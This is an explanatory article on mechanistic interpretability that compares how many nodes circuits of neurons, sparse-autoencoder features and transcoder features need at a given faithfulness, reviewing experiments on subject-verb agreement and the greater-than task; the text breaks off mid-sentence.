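# Circuit size and faithfulness: do feature circuits need fewer nodes than neuron or attention-head circuits?

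## What are the size and the faithfulness of a circuit?

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that accounts for one of the network's behaviours. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, find a circuit by picking a narrow behaviour, such as a language model's use of a plural verb after a plural subject, and looking for the internal units that produce it. The circuit's size is the number of units in it. Its faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when the researchers switch off the rest of the network.

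Neither size nor faithfulness means much alone, because the whole network is a perfectly faithful circuit that explains nothing, and a single unit is tiny but usually reproduces very little of the network's behavior. Researchers therefore compare the sizes of circuits at a fixed faithfulness. Since 2024 they have compared circuits of neurons and attention heads this way with circuits of *features*, which a second network learns to extract from the trained model's activations.

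### Inside a transformer

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream*. It starts as an embedding that depends only on the token, and each layer adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all the outputs so far. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

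Every layer makes two additions. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write them as two equations, given here for one token at layer $l$ with the indices thinned out:

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\big(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)};\ \text{this and earlier tokens}\big)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big)$$

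The first line is attention. An attention head moves information between tokens by reading the stream at one token and writing a result into the stream at another. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so a researcher can remove one head without changing the others in that layer. The second line is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a vector that is typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and then multiplies by a second matrix, the down projection, to return to the stream's width.

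```
residual stream           d numbers per token
      |
      |   up projection, then a nonlinearity on each entry
      v
hidden activations        about 4d numbers    <-- one entry = an MLP NEURON
      |
      |   down projection
      v
MLP output                d numbers           <-- one entry = an OUTPUT COORDINATE
      |
      |   addition
      v
residual stream           d numbers per token
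```

The literature uses the word "neuron" for coordinates of both an MLP's hidden activations and its output. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) applies it to any single coordinate of an internal vector, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reserves it for coordinates in a *privileged basis*, meaning axes that the architecture singles out, most obviously by applying a function to each entry separately. The hidden activations have such axes, but in theory the residual stream does not. One could rotate it, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no reason for an individual coordinate to stand for anything. In practice the coordinates are not wholly arbitrary, which *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, from the AI company Anthropic,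 provisionally traces to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) separates the two uses at the down projection, with MLP activations before it and MLP outputs after it. Calling coordinates of the activations *MLP neurons* and those of the output *output coordinates* keeps them distinct. A count of "neurons" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind was counted.

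Many recent models use a gated MLP, in which two matrices read the stream instead of one. For neuron $i$, they produce the numbers $g_i$ and $u_i$, and the neuron's activation is $a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, point out that this activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and that each sign corresponds to a different direction in the input, so they treat every gated neuron as two units.

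### Polysemantic neurons and learned features

Researchers looked for other units because neurons are hard to interpret. Many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several things with no obvious connection. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes some of the evidence. In a 2013 study, individual neurons in vision models looked no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. In a 2020 study of a small language model, each neuron fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. If a circuit for verb agreement contains a neuron that also fires on three other patterns, readers may learn little from the circuit even if it is correct.

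The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network may have use for more features (properties of the input, such as "the subject is plural") than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, but it can have many more that are nearly orthogonal. If the network gives each feature one of these directions, an active feature looks like a slight activation of many others. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, because two are seldom active at once and a nonlinearity can filter out the small values. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a network with two dimensions and five features represents only the two most important features when all five are often active, and begins to represent more when they are rare.

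The nonlinearity helps even in a smaller case, where a single number represents two sparse features, one as positive values and the other as negative values. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a readout with a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) can recover both features almost perfectly when they are sparse enough, whereas the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each.

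A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. As Shi and colleagues note, features can be orthogonal to each other but rotated relative to the neuron axes, so that every neuron responds to a mixture of features even though no two features share a dimension. How polysemantic neurons appear also depends on which activations one examines. Using Google's Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how readily a judge can tell the examples that activate one unit from those that activate another. Neurons did about as well as learned features on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activation. The generalisation that neurons are uninterpretable therefore looks too strong for their highest activations.

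The response to superposition has been to learn a dictionary of feature directions. The basic tool is the **sparse autoencoder**, or SAE, a small network that takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model and rebuilds it from a few entries of a large dictionary. Marks and colleagues write the result as

$$x = \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is on this input, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of $x$ that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Training minimises the size of the error plus a penalty on the activations that pushes most of them to zero. The average number of features active per token is the dictionary's L0. For Pythia-70M, a small open language model, Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many features as $x$ has dimensions, and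 the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. Because the equation is exact when it includes the error, the features and error together can replace $x$ in the model's computation without changing the output.

An SAE decomposes a vector, though, and doesn't show how the model computes the next vector from it. If one SAE comes before an MLP layer and another after it, a feature in the second is typically a dense combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an early feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one input. We can't tell from that whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

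Their answer is the **transcoder**, which learns to imitate the MLP layer. It reads the layer's input $x$ and predicts the layer's output through a wide set of sparse features:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The training loss is $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z(x)\rVert_1$, where $\lambda_1$ sets how strongly feature activations are penalized. When transcoders replace the MLPs, the direct contribution of an early feature to a later one at the same token is the early feature's activation times a dot product of two weight vectors. The dot product is the same for every input, so we can use it to answer the surname question, at least to the extent that the transcoder copies the MLP accurately. Dunefsky and colleagues call how closely the transcoder matches the MLP "faithfulness",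 which is different from the faithfulness of a circuit.

A **cross-layer transcoder** (CLT) relaxes one more restriction. In the design of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and may write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is then a sum over all layers up to it,

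$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ are the feature activations at layer $\ell'$. The attraction for anyone counting nodes is that something which separate transcoders might represent afresh at each layer can become a single feature. If one swaps all the MLPs of a model for a trained CLT, the result is a *replacement model*. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of their test prompts. These were prompts the original got right without being very sure of the answer. To study a particular prompt they add back what the CLT missed as *error nodes*, much as Marks and colleagues do with $\epsilon(x)$.

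### Circuits, ablation and the faithfulness formula

A model can be treated as a graph whose *nodes* are individual units and whose *edges* are the influences of one unit on another. A circuit is a chosen subset of both, and its size is the number of nodes unless someone specifies edges. Arora et al. and Marks et al. both count the same unit at two token positions as two nodes, so a feature that matters at "parents" and again at the following word adds two to the total.

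The pools of candidate nodes for a circuit differ greatly in size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, but only 234 components when the units are attention heads and whole MLP layers. SAE features fall in between, with about 10,700 to 31,100 candidates per example. The dictionaries are large, but most features are inactive on any one input, and only those whose activation differs between the two inputs being compared can get a score.

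Researchers test a circuit by *ablating* everything outside it, which means replacing those activations with values that carry no information about the particular input. The replacement can be zero, the unit's mean over a dataset, or its value on another input, and the choice can change the score. Marks et al. and Arora et al. mostly use the mean.

They also need a number $m$ for the behaviour. For verb agreement, $m$ can be the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, so that after "The parents" it measures how strongly the model favours "are" over "is". Write $m(M)$ for the average over a set of inputs in the full model, $m(C)$ for the average with everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the average with every node ablated. Faithfulness is then

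$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The formula subtracts the fully mean-ablated model's score because that score may not be zero. The ablated model's activations are averages over the task's own data, so they still contain whatever is common to all the examples, and the subtraction keeps this from counting towards the circuit's faithfulness.

*Complement faithfulness* is the same fraction with $m(M \setminus C)$ in place of $m(C)$, so the circuit is ablated and the rest of the model is kept. It is usually called "completeness", which is confusing because the ideal value is 0. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the rest of the model should do no better than an empty model.

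Take a model that scores 4.0 when intact and 0.5 when fully ablated. A circuit scores 3.3, and its complement scores 0.85.

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{3.3 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = \frac{2.8}{3.5} = 0.80$$

$$\text{complement faithfulness} = \frac{0.85 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = \frac{0.35}{3.5} = 0.10$$

The circuit alone recovers 0.80 of the behaviour, and the rest of the model alone recovers 0.10. These add up to 0.90 rather than 1 because some of the score appears only when both parts are running. The sum can also be far more than 1. If a model has two heads that can each do the job alone, a circuit with only the first will be close to perfectly faithful, and so will its complement, which still has the second. Measuring only the circuit's faithfulness would not reveal the second head.

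Faithfulness can also exceed 1. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes that this happens when the ablated neurons were, on balance, lowering the score. In the example, a circuit that scored 4.35 would have a faithfulness of 1.10. It would describe the model's behavior no better than a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.90, since both circuits' scores differ from the model's by the same amount.

### How to draw a faithfulness curve

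One circuit gives one point. To compare kinds of node, researchers need faithfulness across a range of sizes, and the procedure is much the same from paper to paper:

1. Give every node an attribution score, an estimate of how much it affects $m$.
2. Rank the nodes by the size of their scores and keep the top $k$.
3. Ablate all the others.
4. Measure $m$ on examples that played no part in the scoring, and work out the faithfulness. For complement faithfulness, ablate the top $k$ and keep the others.
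5. Raise $k$ and repeat.

Arora and colleagues score nodes on 300 pairs of sentences and measure faithfulness on 40 others. Marks and colleagues lower a threshold on the score instead of raising $k$ directly, which gives the same kind of curve. Faithfulness is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 when every node is included. With features, it is only guaranteed to reach 1 if the error nodes are included too, because without them the dictionary's reconstruction errors are not corrected. Faithfulness can fall as the circuit grows, since an added node can suppress the behaviour.

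Most of the difficulty is in step 1. The direct way to score a node is *activation patching*, which uses two inputs that differ in the relevant respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". One runs the model on the first (the clean input), replaces one node's value with its value on the second (the patch input), and measures how much $m$ changes. Every node needs its own run, and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model.

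*Attribution patching*, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, replaces all those runs with a gradient. For a node with activation $a$,

$$\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(a) = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}$$

The approximation multiplies how far the activation would move by how steeply the metric changes at the starting point. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every node. Nanda calculates that direct patching would take about 30,000 times as much computation to score each attention head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the same approximation to edges and found circuits by pruning the least important edges.

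A linear approximation of a curved function can be inaccurate when the step is long. Nanda found that the estimate works decently for small components, such as the output of one head, but badly for the whole residual stream. Kramár and colleagues identify two reasons it misses nodes that matter. The first is saturation, where the clean value lies in a flat region of a nonlinearity, so the gradient is almost zero even though the full step would change the output. The second is cancellation, where a node's direct effect and its effect through later layers have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so a small error in either can bring the estimate close to zero.

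Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, have a one-line example of saturation. Let $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ the output changes by 1. The gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so a single-gradient method would conclude that $x$ had no effect. Their remedy, *integrated gradients* (IG), looks at the whole path. The version for a node inside a model is

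$$\hat{I}_{\text{IG}}(a) = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a \,=\, a_{\text{clean}} + \frac{j}{N}(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})}$$

It multiplies the same distance by the average of the slopes at $N$ points along the way. In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the correct change of 1.

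Marks and colleagues use ten steps for IG. They had found that attribution patching gives accurate estimates for most features and errors, but estimates that are too low for the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. IG requires a backward pass for each step, and nodes that feed into one another cannot share a pass. IG scores for a network's inputs add up exactly to the change in output, but Arora and colleagues point out that the variants people apply to internal nodes need not satisfy the original axioms. They get their smallest neuron circuits with RelP, which takes one gradient through a version of the model whose nonlinearities are held fixed.

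The attribution method affects circuit size because the procedure isn't designed to find the smallest circuit. It takes the top $k$ nodes from a ranking, one at a time, without testing which sets of nodes work well together. The $k$ on the curve is the number of nodes required with that ranking, and a better ranking of the same nodes might require fewer. If an attribution method is less accurate for neurons than for features, that alone will make neuron circuits larger.

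### Comparing two curves

With a curve for each kind of node, we can compare the number of nodes $k$ at which each curve reaches a given faithfulness, say 0.80. Marks and colleagues were the first to report a large gap. Fewer than 100 nodes of their feature circuits explained most of Pythia-70M's verb agreement, while explaining half of it took around 1,500 neurons. They defined neurons as coordinates of the model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinearity came before them. Some of the nodes in the feature circuits were SAE errors, each of them an entire vector.

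We therefore have to find out which kind of node needs the smaller $k$ at equal faithfulness. We also have to check whether the answer would change under other equally reasonable choices about which units to call neurons, how much an error node should add to circuit size, and how to ablate and rank nodes.

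## How much smaller were the first feature circuits?

The claim that feature circuits need fewer nodes goes back to one experiment by Marks and colleagues. They posted results for Pythia-70M in 2024 and added Google's Gemma-2-2B in the version of the paper they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. The feature circuits were smaller than the neuron circuits by a factor of about 15 in Pythia-70M and about 100 in Gemma-2-2B.

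### The experiment

Pythia-70M has six layers, and its components exchange vectors of 512 entries. Marks and colleagues trained one SAE on the embeddings and three in every layer, on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each of these 19 SAEs had 64 × 512 = 32,768 features and was trained on about 2 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. Together they have roughly 620,000 features, of which about 1,860 are active on a typical token, based on the sum of the averages reported for each SAE. The neuron circuits draw on 18 vectors of 512 entries, or 9,216 coordinates per token, and practically all of these are non-zero on every input.

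The behaviour was subject-verb agreement in four sentence structures:

| Structure | Prompt | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

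Every prompt had a partner that differed only in whether the relevant subject was singular or plural, such as "The parent" for "The parents". Marks and colleagues plotted one set of faithfulness curves for features and error terms and another for neurons. For both, they used integrated gradients, ablated each node to its mean at its token position, and used a held-out set of sentence pairs. The neuron circuits have no error nodes because neurons are the coordinates of the activation vector, so together they reproduce it exactly.

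The faithfulness scores cover only the later two thirds of each circuit. Components in the early layers mostly process particular words, and the held-out sentences contained different words from those used to find the circuit, so there was little reason to expect the early nodes to carry over. In Pythia-70M, the measurement therefore starts at layer 2, and the embeddings and layers 0 and 1 are left intact. This applies to both kinds of circuit, so it doesn't obviously favour either, but it means the scores don't test the whole route from the words to the verb.

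### Fewer nodes at about half the behaviour

Marks and colleagues summarise the curves with these numbers:

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in a feature circuit that explains most of the behaviour | about 100 or fewer | about 500 |
| Neurons needed to explain half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Feature nodes to ablate before the behaviour disappears | a few | a few |
| Neurons to ablate for the same effect | hundreds | thousands |

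The first two rows compare slightly different levels of faithfulness, "most" for the feature circuits and "half" for the others. If anything, this understates the saving, since the feature circuits would need fewer nodes to reach only half. The paper's text doesn't include a similar pair of numbers for a higher level, such as 0.80 or 0.90, where a circuit would come closer to fully explaining the behaviour.

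The two models' numbers are also not strictly comparable with each other. For Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues used dictionaries of 16,384 features each from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection. These are applied at somewhat different points than the other model's dictionaries (the attention dictionaries, for example, read the vector before the output projection), and there was no suitable dictionary for the embeddings.

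The last two rows concern complement faithfulness. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the behaviour even when all the error nodes stayed in place. This is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the features, because the error nodes couldn't compensate for their loss. It is weaker evidence about how many nodes the behaviour involves, since breaking a computation usually takes fewer nodes than reproducing it.

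The same paper also compares features with neurons while holding the number of nodes fixed. Marks and colleagues turned Pythia-70M into a classifier that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so it could get every training example right by using gender alone. On a balanced test set, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the person's profession only 61.9% of the time. They then ablated the 55 features with the largest effect on the gender signal. Agreement with gender fell to 54.3%, close to chance, and accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%. Ablating 55 neurons picked in the same way gave 73.2% agreement with gender and 75.5% accuracy on profession.

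In Gemma-2-2B the difference was larger. Ablating 43 features lowered agreement with gender from 81.9% to 53.7%, while ablating 43 neurons raised it slightly, to 84.3%. According to Marks and colleagues, the neurons that mattered most for gender were also useful for profession. The ablations differed slightly, setting features to zero and neurons to their means. Still, the result doesn't depend on a faithfulness curve, and it supports the same conclusion as the agreement experiment, that a given number of features isolates a property better than the same number of these neurons.

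### The curves without error nodes

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that an error node can't be compared fairly with a neuron, because an error node is a whole vector. They therefore plot two more curves, one for feature circuits with no error nodes and one for feature circuits whose only error nodes are those of the residual stream.

Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupts the model and limits how faithful a circuit can be, however many features it includes. Removing only the attention and MLP errors does less damage.

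Their measurements of dictionary quality suggest why. Replacing the residual stream after a single layer with the dictionary's reconstruction raised Pythia-70M's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. The same replacement raised the loss by 0.06 to 0.15 for an MLP output and by 0.01 to 0.05 for an attention output. Everything that one layer passes to the next goes through the residual stream, so whatever the dictionary drops there is missing from all later layers. An error in one MLP output affects only one of the terms added together to form the residual stream.

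The circuits with fewer than 100 nodes therefore include error nodes, and how much smaller they are than neuron circuits depends on how many nodes each error node counts as. Only the curve without error nodes compares features alone with neurons, and it doesn't reach the levels of faithfulness where the comparison would be most informative.

### Why this kind of neuron needs so many nodes

The size comparison also depends on the baseline. The "neurons" in this experiment are coordinates of the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, and do not include MLP neurons.

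A small calculation shows how many output coordinates it can take to stand in for one feature. Suppose the model marks a plural subject by adding one fixed direction $v$ to a vector of 512 entries, and that a later component reads the mark by taking a dot product with the same direction. A dictionary that has learned $v$ needs one node for it. Now suppose we have only the coordinates, and keep a set $K$ of them. The later component receives the share

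$$\frac{\sum_{i \in K} v_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{512} v_i^2}$$

of the original signal. If the entries of $v$ look like random draws from a normal distribution, the largest 12% of them hold half of the total. That is about 64 coordinates. To keep nine tenths of the signal we would need about 45% of the entries, or 228.

A circuit that runs through twenty such vectors would need about 1,280 coordinates to pass on half of the signal in each, compared with 20 features. Real circuits are messier, and the dictionaries don't find every direction cleanly, but the calculation gives numbers of the same order of magnitude as those in the experiment. By the same calculation, the number of coordinates should grow with the width of the vector while the number of features stays the same. That fits the bigger gap in Gemma-2-2B, whose vectors are more than four times as wide as Pythia-70M's, although the two models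 differ in many other ways.

So we should expect feature circuits to need far fewer nodes than circuits of output coordinates whenever a model represents things as directions that are not aligned with the axes and a dictionary finds those directions. The experiment confirms that this happens for verb agreement, but it doesn't show how many MLP neurons the same behaviour would need.

### The circuit that people read

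Marks and colleagues also examined individual circuits by hand to see whether the nodes implemented an understandable algorithm. For agreement across a relative clause, they tuned the threshold to get a circuit that was small enough to annotate and had a faithfulness just above 0.2. The Pythia-70M circuit has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21 (69 nodes and 0.19 in the 2024 version of the paper). The Gemma-2-2B circuit has 223 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21.

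The circuits make sense to a reader. In the circuit for agreement across a relative clause, some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs wherever those features are active. Others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and help move the subject's number to the last token, where the model predicts the verb. The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares more than 85% of its features with the relative-clause circuit.

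The features were also easier to interpret individually. Marks and colleagues recruited raters from an online group of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety and asked them to score interpretability from 0 to 100. The 30 features with the largest effects on agreement across a relative clause averaged 62.3, compared with 30.2 for the 30 neurons with the largest effects and 52.8 for random features.

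But a faithfulness of 0.21 with 86 nodes seems inconsistent with a curve on which 100 nodes or fewer explain most of the behaviour. This is partly because the curve averages over four structures. Longer prompts can need more nodes, since a feature counts once for each token at which it matters, and "The athlete that the managers like" has six words while a simple prompt such as "The parents" has two. The average at this size can still pass 0.5 with agreement across a relative clause at only 0.21, as long as the other three structures average about 0.6.

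That may not be the whole explanation, because a later re-run without the simple structure produced about the same number of nodes. The early layers probably matter too. The count of 86 includes the entire circuit, and more than half of those nodes belong to a group that detects the subject's grammatical number and extends from the embeddings to layer 4. But the faithfulness of 0.21 covers only layer 2 onwards. If the node counts on the curve also leave out the earlier layers, this circuit belongs well to the left of 86, where we would expect a lower score.

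The two results are therefore compatible, but they describe different circuits. The circuit that Marks and colleagues labelled and explained reproduces about a fifth of the behaviour. In Gemma-2-2B, 223 nodes reproduce about a fifth, and about 500 reproduce more than half. Explaining most of the behaviour requires a larger circuit than the ones in the case study.

### Re-runs and other behaviours

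Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) repeated the Pythia-70M comparison in *RelP* to test their attribution method. They used the same dictionaries and three of the four structures, omitting the simple one. About 100 features again accounted for most of the behaviour, while accounting for half of it took roughly 1,500 neurons. Removing the error nodes had the same effects as before. Drastically cutting the model's performance again required removing hundreds of neurons but only a few feature nodes.

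Their method, RelP, produced full feature circuits about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients, using a fraction of the computation. It produced better neuron circuits, which suggests that the original ranking had somewhat inflated the number of neurons needed, though it also improved the feature circuits that excluded attention and MLP errors.

This re-run reproduced the original numbers, but it didn't test whether they would hold with different dictionaries or a different baseline. Arora and colleagues describe their own later work as the first to apply RelP to individual MLP neurons, so the neurons in this re-run were presumably output coordinates again.

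Feature circuits for other behaviours have not always been so small. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies garden-path sentences, whose opening suggests a reading that turns out to be wrong. For example, "She knew the answer" sounds complete until the next word is "was". The metric was the model's preference between a continuation that fits the first reading and one that doesn't. For one type of sentence, the Pythia-70M circuit had a faithfulness of 0.20. Another circuit scored 3.48, probably because it lacked many of the features that shift the preference the other way. Two circuits in the larger Gemma 2 model scored 0.07 and 0.23.

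The test behind these scores was generous, because it kept the features of the earliest layers without counting them toward circuit size. Even so, getting close to a faithfulness of 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and thousands in the Gemma model. We can't tell from this how many neurons the same sentences would need, so the advantage of features over neurons could be just as large at that level. But "about 100 nodes" describes circuits for subject-verb agreement at moderate faithfulness, not feature circuits in general.

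*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result on the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Its circuits come from a sparse regression that estimates how strongly each feature depends on earlier ones, rather than from a ranking by attribution scores. Small sets of features again accounted for a substantial part of the model's decisions, and the circuits performed about as well as those from Marks and colleagues' procedure. Small feature circuits can therefore be found outside verb agreement and with more than one search method.

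None of this replaces the output coordinates with MLP neurons. Arora and colleagues made that replacement in 2026 for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the same sentences and building on the same code. They found neuron circuits far smaller than the original ones. Nobody appears to have done this for Pythia-70M, the model that the figures of 100 and 1,500 come from.

In the closest work in the same family of models, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement across a prepositional phrase in Pythia-410m and Pythia-1b. They found that 18 MLP neurons and one attention head carry most of the signal in Pythia-1b. Ablating them removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing their values with those from a sentence whose subject has the opposite number moved the preference 83% of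 the way to its value for that sentence.

Eighteen is far fewer than 1,500, but these percentages don't measure faithfulness. Both tests leave the rest of the model working normally, whereas a faithfulness test sets the rest of the model's activations to their means. Neurons that can flip the verb in a working model might not be able to produce it on their own. Yao and colleagues also assembled this circuit partly by hand, and say it is incomplete because a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal.

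They also found that the number of neurons needed depends on how long the model has trained. In one run of Pythia-410m, the set of neurons at the subject needed to reach 50% on both tests shrank from 766 after 2,000 training steps to 12 at the end, although the model was already good at agreement by step 2,000. Their results give reason to suspect that much of the original 1,500 came from using output coordinates, but they don't show how much, because they used a different model and different tests and had no feature circuits for comparison.

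## How much do transcoders and cross-layer transcoders save?

Transcoders should make circuits smaller because they let a researcher trace a computation through an MLP layer without listing the neurons inside it. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this in 2024 on one layer of GPT-2 small. Unlike Marks and colleagues, they compared features with MLP neurons. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues built cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) that stand in for all of a model's MLP layers together. CLTs gave shorter and more complete explanations than separate transcoders for each layer, and both did better than neurons, though the result for neurons depends on a restriction that Arora and colleagues have criticised.

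### Tracing a feature through an MLP

Suppose one SAE feature, with activation $z$, comes before an MLP layer and another, with activation $z'$, comes after it. A standard estimate of how much the first contributes to the second is $z$ times a gradient that passes through $y$, the vector of neuron activations:

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

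Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. An SAE feature typically combines many of them, so a circuit that lists them may need thousands of nodes to link two features. A researcher can instead record only the total effect of one feature on the other, but that total holds for only one input because the slopes of the neurons' activation functions, $\partial y/\partial z$, change with the input.

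Transcoders avoid this choice, since the link between two of their features is an activation times a fixed dot product. The two vectors in the product are the one that the earlier feature writes (its decoder vector) and the one that the later feature reads with (its encoder vector). Feature $i$ in layer $l$ contributes

$$\underbrace{z^{(l,i)}(x)}_{\text{changes with the input}}\ \underbrace{\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{(l,i)}\cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')}\big)}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}$$

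to feature $i'$ in a later layer $l'$ at the same token, before that feature's ReLU. The connection has two nodes and no neurons between them. If the contribution comes from another token through an attention head, the fixed part also includes the head's weights, and the changing part includes how strongly the head attends to that token.

To build a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature in a late layer and keep only the strongest contributions to it. They repeat this for each of those contributions, for a set number of steps, and then merge the paths into one graph.

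Transcoder features seem to be about as good as SAE features. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, transcoders matched or beat SAEs on the trade-off between the number of active features and the model's loss, though the learning rate was tuned only on transcoders, which may have slightly disadvantaged the SAEs. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers found 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features.

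### Features and neurons in the greater-than task

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoder features directly with neurons, using prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 37. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 10 is important for this task. They ran all 100 prompts of this form, one for each two-digit ending of the start year, and picked the 100 transcoder features and the 100 MLP neurons in that layer whose activations varied most across prompts. They then kept the top $k$ features or neurons, set the rest of the layer's units to zero, and measured how much more probability the model gave to later years than to earlier ones.

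For every $k$ below 24, features did better than the same number of neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, while matching them took many more neurons. The results appear only as a plot, so there is no exact ratio to compare with the factors of 15 and 100 from Marks and colleagues.

At the 24th feature, performance dropped sharply. This feature raised the logits of all the years about equally, which doesn't help the model choose between them. It was in the ranking because its activation varied a lot, and the researchers plotted a second curve without it. Even the full transcoder performed worse than the original model, whereas keeping all 3,072 neurons would reproduce the layer exactly.

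This is a better test than the one on verb agreement because it compares with MLP neurons, but it is narrower because only layer 10 was cut down. Every other layer kept all its neurons, so $k$ isn't the size of a circuit for the whole behaviour.

Two choices may also have made the neurons look worse than they are. First, the experiment ranked units by variance, and the 24th feature shows that a unit can vary widely without helping. If this is more common among neurons than features, ranking by effect on the output would narrow the gap. Second, the experiment set unused units to zero. Transcoder features are usually zero, but GPT-2 neurons rarely are, so zeroing thousands of them can push the layer's output away from its normal range even if none of them carries information about the year. Replacing them with their means would have removed that disadvantage. The experiment is good evidence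 that a few features can summarise this layer, but weaker evidence about how many neurons it would take.

### Replacing all the MLPs

Ameisen and colleagues extended the approach to whole models. They trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The feature activations at layer $\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\big)$$

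where $x^\ell$ is the residual stream and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises

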